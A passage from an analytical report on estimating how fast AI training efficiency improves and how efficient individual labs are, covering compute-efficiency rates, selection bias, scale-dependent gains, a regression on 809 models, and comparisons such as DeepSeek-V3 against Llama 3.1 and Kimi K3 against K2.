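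People inside the labs have better data but publish little of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year", according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately conservative 3× but mentions the newer estimate of 6×.

The rate may also have risen. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a lasting speed-up in the data up to 2023, but their 2025 study found a break in April 2024, after which the best models gained 0.69 capability units a year instead of 0.35. With $k = 0.168$ and the same growth in compute throughout, that would mean a rate of about 2× a year before the break and 14× after it. METR's data also suggest a speed-up. If the time horizon now doubles every four months, as it may have done since 2024, the calculation by Whitfill and colleagues gives about 25× instead of 3.5×.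 Some of the apparent speed-up comes from reasoning training, which also raises the compute spent on each answer. The test for a break is also unreliable. On artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

### When labs choose compute to suit their methods

The 2024 study assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could badly distort the result. Labs test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute to spend on a large run. If labs with better methods tend to spend more or less than others, a statistical fit will mix the effect of methods with the effect of compute.

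Suppose the true value of $k$ is 0.168, so that ten times the compute adds about 9 ECI points, and the true rate of progress is 6× a year. Suppose also that in a given year, lab A trains with ten times as much compute as lab B.

- **Lab A also has methods that are three times as efficient.** Its model scores about 14 points higher. An analyst who assumes equal methods concludes that ten times the compute buys 14 points. That explains most of the field's improvement over time, and the estimated rate of progress drops to about 2× a year.
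- **Lab B has the methods that are three times as efficient.** Lab A's model scores only about 5 points higher. Compute now seems to buy very little, so better methods have to explain nearly all the improvement, and the estimated rate rises to about 120× a year.

Labs with better methods could plausibly train with either more compute or less. The richest labs can hire the best researchers, which would make good methods and large training runs go together. But a lab with better methods might also need less compute to beat its competitors, and use no more than that.

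Whitfill used a simulation to estimate the size of the error. He kept the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, gave the models random differences in the quality of their methods, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when models with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to use less (−0.5). Whitfill cautions that these numbers depend on how much the labs differ, which he had to assume.

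He also pointed to a sign that the 2024 study's estimate is too high. The exponent $\beta$, which describes how fast loss falls with more data, is about 0.04 in the study but about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed. The study divides by $\beta$ to calculate the yearly rate, which is the logarithm of $g$, so that rate could be nine times too high. Correcting it would mean that the compute needed falls by only around 10% a year.

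That correction is probably much too large. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument and notes that the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study found that loss fell with compute to the power of about 0.05, which it compares with the almost identical 0.048 from experiments by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Experiments without selection bias have therefore produced both high and low exponents, so a mismatch with one of them does not establish that labs' choices caused the difference.

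The later statistical fits are less prone to this problem. Ho and colleagues (2025) and Whitfill and his co-authors estimated the effect of compute within model families that share a training recipe, so differences between labs could not distort it. However, they rely on only two or three families, nearly all from Meta. Differences between labs could still distort the 20× regression.

A trend line can also make a difference between labs look like progress over time. This happens when a lab with plenty of compute but mediocre methods is the first to reach a given level of capability, and a more efficient lab reaches it soon after. This may have happened with Grok 3.

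Whitfill suggests looking for something that changes how much compute labs have without changing their methods. Export controls probably don't qualify, because a lab that can't buy enough chips also has more reason to work on efficiency.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. Frontier progress is the gain in capability that better methods give a lab already building the most capable models. Researchers can measure catch-up progress directly by plotting the compute needed to reach a fixed capability over time. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training a model with 2024 methods and a 2026 compute budget, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models instead.

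Catch-up progress is probably faster. A trailing lab can train on the outputs of stronger models, and it already knows that its target is achievable. It can also tune its models for benchmarks that did not exist when the earlier model came out, which makes catch-up look faster than it is.

The observed gains of the best models also limit how fast frontier training efficiency can have improved. With $k = 0.168$ and compute growing a little over fourfold a year, efficiency growth of 60× a year would have raised the best models by about 0.94 units a year. They gained 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Growth of 10× a year would give 0.64, near the top of that interval. Frontier progress of 60× would be possible only if extra compute raised capability far less than it appears to in the Llama families.

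Analysts estimating a rival's capability usually need the catch-up rate, because most rivals trail the best public models. Anson Ho's 10× is a sensible central value for that rate, since it lies between the 6× from the statistical fit and Scher's 16×. Analysts need the frontier rate to judge whether a rival could overtake the leaders, or to estimate what a leading lab has built but not released. For the frontier rate, roughly 3× to 6× fits the evidence better.

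Suppose a rival trains with a fifth of the compute used for the best model of a year ago. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, its effective compute is twice that of the older model. This puts it about 3 ECI points above last year's best model and about 11 below today's. At 3× a year, it would be 2 points below last year's best. If the catch-up rate puts a rival ahead of every existing model, the analyst should redo the calculation with the frontier rate, because the catch-up rate applies only to labs behind the frontier.

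Trend lines also follow the most efficient model at each date, and most labs are less efficient than that. Applying 10× or 16× to a particular rival assumes that it has kept pace with the record holders, and overstates its capability if it hasn't. The estimate is too low when the reference model was unusually wasteful, as Grok 3 may have been, because even an ordinary lab would need much less compute to match it.

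### Choosing a recent reference model

The uncertainty in $g$ compounds with time, so an older reference model gives a much less certain estimate. The table uses Anson Ho's 80% interval and $k = 0.168$.

| Age of reference model | $E$ at 2× a year | $E$ at 10× a year | $E$ at 50× a year | Gap between low and high (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 6 |
| 1 year | 2 | 10 | 50 | 13 |
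| 2 years | 4 | 100 | 2,500 | 26 |

The last column somewhat overstates the problem, because a high $g$ tends to go with a low $k$. Even so, an estimate based on a two-year-old reference model is nearly useless. If the reference model is from the past six months, the date adds less uncertainty than not knowing what share of its chips the rival used in the run.

A yearly average can also be inaccurate over a few months, because progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress. An analyst who knows that a major new technique appeared between the reference model and the rival's training run should adjust for it separately.

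The studies date models by release or publication, so $t$ should be the time between the two models' releases. Using the start of the rival's training run instead would understate the gain. Finding a recent reference model is harder, since leading labs often keep their training compute secret. An analyst may have to choose between an older model with a published figure and a newer one, such as GPT-4.5, with only outside estimates.

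## Why an efficiency gain measured at one scale may not hold at another

The efficiency gain from many methods depends on the size of the training run, but multiplying by $g^t$ gives every lab the same gain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other methods barely help small runs but help large ones enormously. An analyst therefore can't assume that a method helps a rival with few chips as much as it helps a leading lab.

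### What the newer components are worth in a small model

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. In a very small model (3.6 million parameters), they replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

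| Component | What it does | Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Shapes the output of each unit in the network | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Positional encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | Applied before each block instead of after | 1.87× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how fast parameters change during the run | Older schedules to cosine decay | under 1.05× |
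| Optimiser | Turns errors into parameter adjustments | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

Each of these is worth less than a factor of two, and they overlap. When the researchers reverted the activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and schedule together, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate results. They attribute the difference to components working best alongside others from the same period, which means that removing one at a time exaggerates its value. They also found that papers introducing a method report much larger gains than later papers that compare it with others. An analyst who multiplies all the gains in a rival's technical reports will therefore overestimate its efficiency factor, probably by a lot.

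### A steeper line and a shifted line

The bigger gains came from changing the whole design. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, with transformers of up to 29 million parameters, and fitted each with

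$$L - 1.9 = a F^{-\gamma}$$

where $L$ is loss, $F$ is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and $\gamma$ is its steepness. They found $\gamma = 0.093$ for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

To match a transformer trained with $F$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $F^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $F^{1.39}$. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as $F^{0.39}$, which is about 2.5 times for every tenfold increase in compute. The measurements fit this. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$. (A later revision of the paper puts the first figure at 7.9.)

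Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method shifts the line relating capability to compute sideways without changing its slope. If a leading lab and a rival with a tenth of its compute both adopt a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of five at any scale, both improve by the same amount, and the rival stays about 9 ECI points behind.

Now suppose the method makes the line steeper, as the transformer did, and cuts the compute needed by a factor of five at the leader's scale but only a factor of two at the rival's. Even if the rival copies the method perfectly and its model improves, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 10 times to about 25, and the gap between their models widens from 9 ECI points to about 13.

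Practically all labs now use transformers, so the switch to them no longer explains differences in efficiency between labs. The slope $k$ from the Llama families also already includes its effect. Newer methods whose efficiency gains also change with scale are the problem for an estimator.

### How two changes add up to most of the progress

To compare their results with the 22,000×, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a frontier run in 2023. At that scale the gains are:

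- 352× from replacing the LSTM with a transformer sized by the rules of 2020
- 3.7× from correcting those rules
- 2.6× from everything else, including an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token

The product is about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for almost 90% of it.

The Chinchilla rebalancing, named after the DeepMind model that demonstrated it in 2022, corrected the sizing rules. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised that as training compute $F$ grows, most of it should go into a larger model, with parameters growing as $F^{0.73}$ and training tokens only as $F^{0.27}$. The Chinchilla researchers found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Labs that followed the older advice built models that were too big for the amount of text they trained on. This wasted little compute at $10^{20}$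 FLOP, but about nine-tenths of it at $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

If this account is right, much of the measured progress came from running larger and larger experiments with a couple of old ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from the paper's first version. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but it would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and most of that gain would have come from the transformer. A rival whose training runs have stopped growing could therefore improve more slowly than the historical rate suggests.

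The rate of efficiency improvement also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts models that are identical except that each uses more compute than the last. They assume these models have a constant 2× advantage over ordinary transformers, so efficiency doesn't improve relative to that baseline, but it improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs.

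### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the headline number depends on extending a line by a factor of 100,000 in compute, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic. When the researchers changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fit unchanged at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The total in the paper's first version was 6,930×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every variation, so that finding is much more secure than the size of the total.

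Engineers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but hardly anyone has tried to train large LSTMs. With as much tuning, the LSTM's line might be steeper. The study also leaves out post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, since a model has to succeed at some tasks before it can learn from its successes, but it found no clean measurement of this.

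In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which relies heavily on the paper, Steven Byrnes guesses that better core algorithms, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. On this view, the 2024 estimate of rapid yearly progress mostly reflects old inventions giving larger gains as training runs got bigger.

Commenters on the post raised two good objections. One noted that the 2024 dataset contains many models from after 2018, at different scales. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should in principle have shown no progress, although compute and date are so closely correlated that it might have shown some anyway. Another listed 15 techniques that the experiments left out, all used in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2. Hans Gundlach replied that these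 techniques matter but fall outside the paper's period, which ends in 2023.

Ho accepts that scale dependence explains an important part of the efficiency gains but doubts that it explains all of them. In the year before his February 2026 newsletter, capabilities kept improving without much growth in training compute. The trend lines for 2023 to 2025 are also hard to explain by scale dependence, because the compute needed for a given score was still falling years after the whole field had adopted transformers.

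### The case for better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, that implies a million-fold gain between two models whose designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data explains much of this, and credits the best argument for that view to researcher Beren Millidge. Labs used to train on largely raw web pages, but now use heavily filtered and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks that benchmarks test. They also pay so much for data that Surge AI, which sells it to them, had more than $1 billion in revenue. This spending shows that labs value data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

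*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The researchers trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the required compute by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes reduced it by a factor of about 15, far less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

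Gains from better data may well be smaller in large runs. A small model has little capacity to spare, so poor text crowds out good text, while a large model can absorb both. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that filtering can even become harmful. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, it beat all five filtered versions once training had passed over it enough times.

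Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on a standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ FLOP. That is thousands of times more than the worked estimate of $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so filtering should still help at today's scales, though perhaps by less than 12×.

The two explanations, scale dependence and better training data, apply to partly different evidence. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study measured loss on standard texts, which better data improves only a little, so scale dependence is the better explanation for the older figures. Data better explains the newer ones, because most later estimates use benchmarks, where well-chosen data helps a lot.

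### Speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The training text is also fixed, so better data can't explain any of the improvement. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the baseline took 45 minutes in early 2024. Contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds by that autumn, a 19-fold gain.

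Better algorithms can still save a lot of compute, at least in a tiny model. But part of the gain comes from using the chips better, for example through 8-bit arithmetic, and should be counted as utilisation. METR (2026), which counted 77 records in the contest up to March 2026, cautions that what works at this size may look very different in models with over 100 billion parameters. The contest's records also show little about ideas that failed.

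The speedup from Muon, an optimiser that is one of the contest's best-known techniques, shrank in tests on larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers after tuning each carefully. The fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, about the size used in the speedrun. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as fast.

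Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has applied many of the speedrun's methods to nanochat, a project for training small chatbots cheaply. Reaching GPT-2's level now costs $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, according to Karpathy's figures, quoted by Willison (2026). Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from better use of it, 5× from better algorithms and 8× from better data. These are guesses, but if they are about right, only the 40× from algorithms and data belongs in the efficiency factor.

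### Recording the scale with the factor

An efficiency factor should always be given with the scale at which it was measured and the recipe it is compared with, as in "3× at $10^{25}$ FLOP, compared with Llama 3.1". The gains from some known methods grow with scale, while the gains from others shrink.

| Method | Effect of a larger run on the gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | Grows | 6.3× at $10^{15}$ FLOP, 26× at $3 \times 10^{16}$ |
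| Chinchilla rebalancing | Grows | Almost nothing at $10^{20}$ FLOP, 3.7× at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Mixture of experts | Probably grows | Over 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters |
| Newer optimisers | Shrinks | 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Data filtering | Shrinks, then reverses | Loses to unfiltered text once compute is high enough |

The mixture-of-experts figure comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which trained over 300 models and found that the saving rises as a power of compute. This conflicts with the constant 2× saving that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

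If a rival's training run is within a factor of three of the scale where the gain was measured, an analyst can usually ignore the difference in scale. Even a gain that grew as steeply with scale as the transformer's would change the estimate by less than 2 ECI points. Across a factor of 100, such a gain would change it by about 7 points. Applying a leading lab's figure to a rival's much smaller run overstates the rival's capability if the gain grows with scale, and understates it if the gain shrinks. When nobody knows whether the gain grows or shrinks, the analyst should widen the range in both directions, or choose a reference model trained with about as much compute as the rival's.

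## Estimating how efficient one lab is relative to another

Two labs that train at the same date with the same compute can still produce models of different strength. An analyst can allow for this by multiplying the field-wide factor by one for the lab:

$$E = g^{\,t} \times r$$

Here $r$ is the lab's efficiency relative to a typical lab at the same date. An $r$ of 3 corresponds to about 4 ECI points.

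Researchers can estimate $r$ by fitting a regression to hundreds of models and looking for labs whose models score better than their compute and date predict. They can also compare pairs of models with known or estimated training compute. The two methods give opposite answers on whether OpenAI or DeepSeek is more efficient.

### A regression on 809 models

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT made the largest attempt at the first method in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and they corrected the scores for guessing. Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The researchers gathered the token counts by hand from developers' pages and papers.

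They then fitted

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} F + \text{period effect} + \text{developer effect} + \text{residual}$$

where $y$ is a model's score and $F$ its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. Log-odds keep rising steadily with compute when the score itself flattens out near 100%.

The period effect measures progress shared by the whole field across three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer effect measures what one lab's models still have in common after accounting for that progress. Ten well-known developers each have their own effect, measured against a baseline of small developers. The residual is the part specific to a single model.

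The slope $\beta$ came out at 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. To turn a developer effect into an efficiency factor $M$, the researchers asked how much extra compute would raise the score by the same amount:

$$\beta \log_{10} M = \text{effect} \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = 10^{\,\text{effect}/\beta}$$

For example, Google's effect is 0.627, so a small developer would need $10^{0.627/0.789} \approx 6.2$ times Google's compute to get the same score.

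| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Efficiency factor relative to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| 01-AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |
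| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 62 |

(The last column comes from rounded coefficients. The study gives 60.5 for Microsoft and a maximum of about 61.)

The ranking alone should make an analyst suspicious. DeepSeek, which became famous for efficiency, comes last, and nobody thought the top two labs were leading the field.

Models from the same lab also differ greatly in efficiency. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 10th percentile of its developer's range would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Most models are therefore within about a factor of six of their lab's average, in either direction. On MATH Level 5, a mathematics benchmark, the spread is 186×. Even a perfect estimate of a lab's average efficiency would leave a lot of uncertainty about its next model.

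### OpenAI against DeepSeek

To compare two labs, an analyst subtracts one effect from the other before converting. For OpenAI and DeepSeek, this gives

$$10^{(0.805 - 0.282)/0.789} = 10^{0.66} \approx 4.6$$

So OpenAI appears to be 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, an advantage of about 6 ECI points. But the difference between the effects is only 0.523, and both have sizeable standard errors. The standard error of the difference depends on how the two errors are correlated. If they are independent, it is

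$$\sqrt{0.692^2 + 0.224^2} \approx 0.73$$

The standard error of the difference can't be below $0.692 - 0.224 = 0.468$, however the two errors are correlated. Even in that best case, the difference is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, and the usual threshold for a real difference is about two. The 95% interval for OpenAI's relative efficiency would run from 0.3× to 67× in that case, and from 0.07× to about 300× if the errors were independent. An analyst can't determine from the regression which of the two labs is more efficient.

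The efficiency estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably have the largest standard errors because their models use far more compute than those of small developers. Estimating what a small developer would have achieved at that scale means extending the regression line far beyond that developer's data, where a slight error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate.

The very small standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia are misleading in a different way. Their calculation treats each developer's models as one group. But the regression fits each named developer's average exactly, so the standard errors leave out the noise in that average. A lab with only a handful of models can therefore have a tiny standard error.

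### How the data affect the ranking

The study's appendix puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP. The usual formula gives that figure if you count all 671 billion of V3's parameters. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with only 37 billion active parameters, so the right figure is about $10^{24.5}$, 18 times lower.

This error makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it is. If it affected all of DeepSeek's models equally, correcting it would raise the lab's factor from 2.3 to about 40. The real correction is smaller, because some of DeepSeek's earlier models use all their parameters for every token. A corrected dataset would also have a different slope. Still, DeepSeek's last place may be largely due to how the researchers counted parameters.

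For closed models, the compute figures are mostly guesses. Mertens and colleagues took 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates of parameters and tokens, and acknowledged that these estimates are very uncertain. The resulting figure for GPT-4.5 is $10^{27.6}$ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take more than three and a half years to do that much computation. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips and training time implies $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ to $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 8 to 36 times less.

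Small models made with the help of large ones distort the top of the table. Among models from major developers that scored at least 15%, Nvidia's Minitron 4B used the least training compute, at $10^{21.4}$ FLOP. Google's Flan-UL2, the first model to reach this level, used 50 times as much. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had taken about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly 300 times the study's figure for Minitron.

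Microsoft similarly trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models. The researchers list access to such teacher models as one source of a developer's advantage, which is reasonable for explaining scores. But a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so an analyst estimating the strongest model a rival can build should not expect a factor of 61 to apply.

The developer effects also change with the set of models. The researchers ran the regression again on 122 models from major developers, and then on the half of those with the most compute. Their coefficients give these efficiencies relative to DeepSeek:

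| Developer | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers | The 61 of those with the most compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Microsoft | 27 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Qwen | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Meta | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Microsoft's huge advantage almost disappears among large models, as one would expect if it came from small models trained with good teacher models. Qwen goes from three times as efficient as DeepSeek to about a sixth as efficient. An analyst interested in a rival's best model should give more weight to the last column, but it is based on only 61 models, and DeepSeek-V3's inflated compute affects it too.

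The slope also falls, from 0.789 in the full sample to 0.467 among the large models. Every factor is calculated by dividing by the slope, so the same difference in scores implies a much larger difference in efficiency when the slope is low.

Some checks came out better. The developer effects stayed similar when the researchers replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth monthly trend. They also found no clear sign that the slope had changed over time. These checks make it less likely that a lab looks efficient only because it released its models late in a period, but they can't correct wrong compute figures.

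The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. The study does not estimate separate effects for Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, which are now among the leading Chinese labs. Even accurate estimates for 2023 and 2024 would be a poor guide to labs that have since changed their staff and methods and now put far more effort into reinforcement learning.

### How much of the frontier is compute

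Mertens and colleagues also concluded that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. If that is right, $r$ matters much less when estimating the capability of a leading lab than of a small one.

They compared the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model-specific residual subtracted 1.3. Compute alone more than accounts for the improvement, and GPT-4.5 appears unusually inefficient.

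That inefficiency may not be real. The regression would produce a residual of −1.3 if the compute figure for GPT-4.5 were about 40 times too high, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests an error nearly that large. With Epoch AI's range and the same slope, compute contributes 1.7 to 2.2 of the 2.5, or roughly 70% to 90%.

DeepSeek-V3 is a harder case for the claim. It has the highest score in the data, 73.2%, once the 16 models with guessed compute are removed. Counting only active parameters, V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the study's slope, the extra compute accounts for only a quarter of V3's gain over Llama 2 70B. The rest must come from better methods and data, including any gain from V3's design, which uses few parameters at a time.

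So compute explains most of the gain in a very large model such as GPT-4.5, but a lab with much less compute came fairly close by other means. An analyst should not assume that $r$ is near 1 just because a rival's models are near the frontier.

### Comparing models directly

If two models have known training compute and capability, the equation for capability gives their relative efficiency without a regression:

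$$\frac{E_A}{E_B} = \frac{F_B}{F_A} \times e^{(C_A - C_B)/k}$$

In ECI points, $k$ is about 4. To get $r$ for lab A relative to lab B, the analyst then divides by $g^t$, where A's model came out $t$ years after B's.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case. DeepSeek disclosed that it has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times 37 \times 10^9 \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

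The lab also reported 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training on H800s. At the H800's 16-bit peak, those hours could supply about $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so utilisation was about 35%. That rate is plausible for an 8-bit run on chips with slow connections, which makes the disclosed figures believable.

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 11.5 times as much as DeepSeek used for V3. In DeepSeek's tests on MMLU-Pro, V3 scored slightly higher, 75.9% against 73.3%. V3 came out five months later. If training efficiency across the field was improving tenfold a year, those five months account for a factor of 2.6, leaving DeepSeek about 4 times as efficient as Meta. If it was improving threefold a year, DeepSeek would be about 7 times as efficient.

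The full-sample regression estimates that Meta is twice as efficient as DeepSeek, so the two methods' results differ by a factor of eight or more. The direct comparison is much more trustworthy because both labs published their parameters and tokens. But it covers only one pair of models, and Meta chose a design that uses every parameter for every token. Mixture of experts, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, could alone account for most of the difference, and Meta could adopt it in its next model.

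### The $5.6 million run

DeepSeek's stated cost for V3, $5.6 million, received far more attention than the model's FLOP count. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours, including post-training and the extension to longer texts, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said the total excluded earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries, the cost of buying and housing the chips, and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1.

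Those exclusions are large. Final training runs took between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending at the three companies Epoch AI examined. If V3 took a similar share at DeepSeek, the compute for the whole research programme cost about $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek trained other models in the same period, so V3's share may have been lower and the total higher.

The fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of another final training run at the same rental price, though people often compare it with what American companies spend on AI in a year or on a data centre. Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1-405B, which comes to $62 million at $2 an hour. That is 11 times as much, almost the same as the ratio of the two runs' FLOP, so the cost adds nothing to the efficiency estimate beyond what the compute figures already provide.

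Prices charged to users are even less informative, because a lab sets them according to its profit margins, its competitors and the cost of running the model, none of which depends much on how efficiently it trained. DeepSeek R1 was cheap to use when it appeared, and commentators credited its design, its reliance on reinforcement learning and the ingenuity that export controls had forced on its engineers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was also close to the frontier at release, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot did not price it as a discount substitute. It cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

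### R1 against o1

DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025 and performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. R1's estimated training compute is about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which includes V3's pre-training and an allowance for reinforcement learning. OpenAI has never disclosed o1's training compute, but a speculative figure is $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would make DeepSeek ten times as efficient before any adjustment for date. The regression gave the opposite result, with OpenAI 4.6 times as efficient.

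The adjustment depends on which date an analyst uses for o1. OpenAI released the full version about six weeks before R1, so if efficiency improves 10× a year, DeepSeek's advantage falls from 10× to about 7.5×. Counting from the September 2024 preview reduces it to between 4× and 5×. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, most of its compute went into a model seven months older than V3. Counting from GPT-4o reduces the advantage to about 2.4×.

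The estimate of o1's compute is quite possibly off by a factor of three, which would change all these results by the same factor. At the low end, DeepSeek's advantage would disappear. DeepSeek also benefited from knowing that reasoning training worked, and OpenAI has accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The comparison suggests that DeepSeek used less compute than OpenAI for similar performance, but it can't support a specific value of $r$.

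### Kimi K3 and what a 2.5× gain measures

Labs sometimes report their own efficiency gains. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a year after Kimi K2. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the improvement in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2 at about 2.5× and attributes it to a new design and better training and data recipes.

Both are mixture-of-experts models, and K3 is much larger:

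| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.0 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Routed experts per layer | 384 | 896 |
| Routed experts active per token | 8 | 16 |
| Longest text in training | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

Moonshot changed three parts of the design. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers use a fixed-size memory instead. For each new token, the model weakens older entries, erases what it stored under a similar key, and writes the new information. A fixed-size memory can't preserve every detail of a long text, so every fourth layer still uses full attention.

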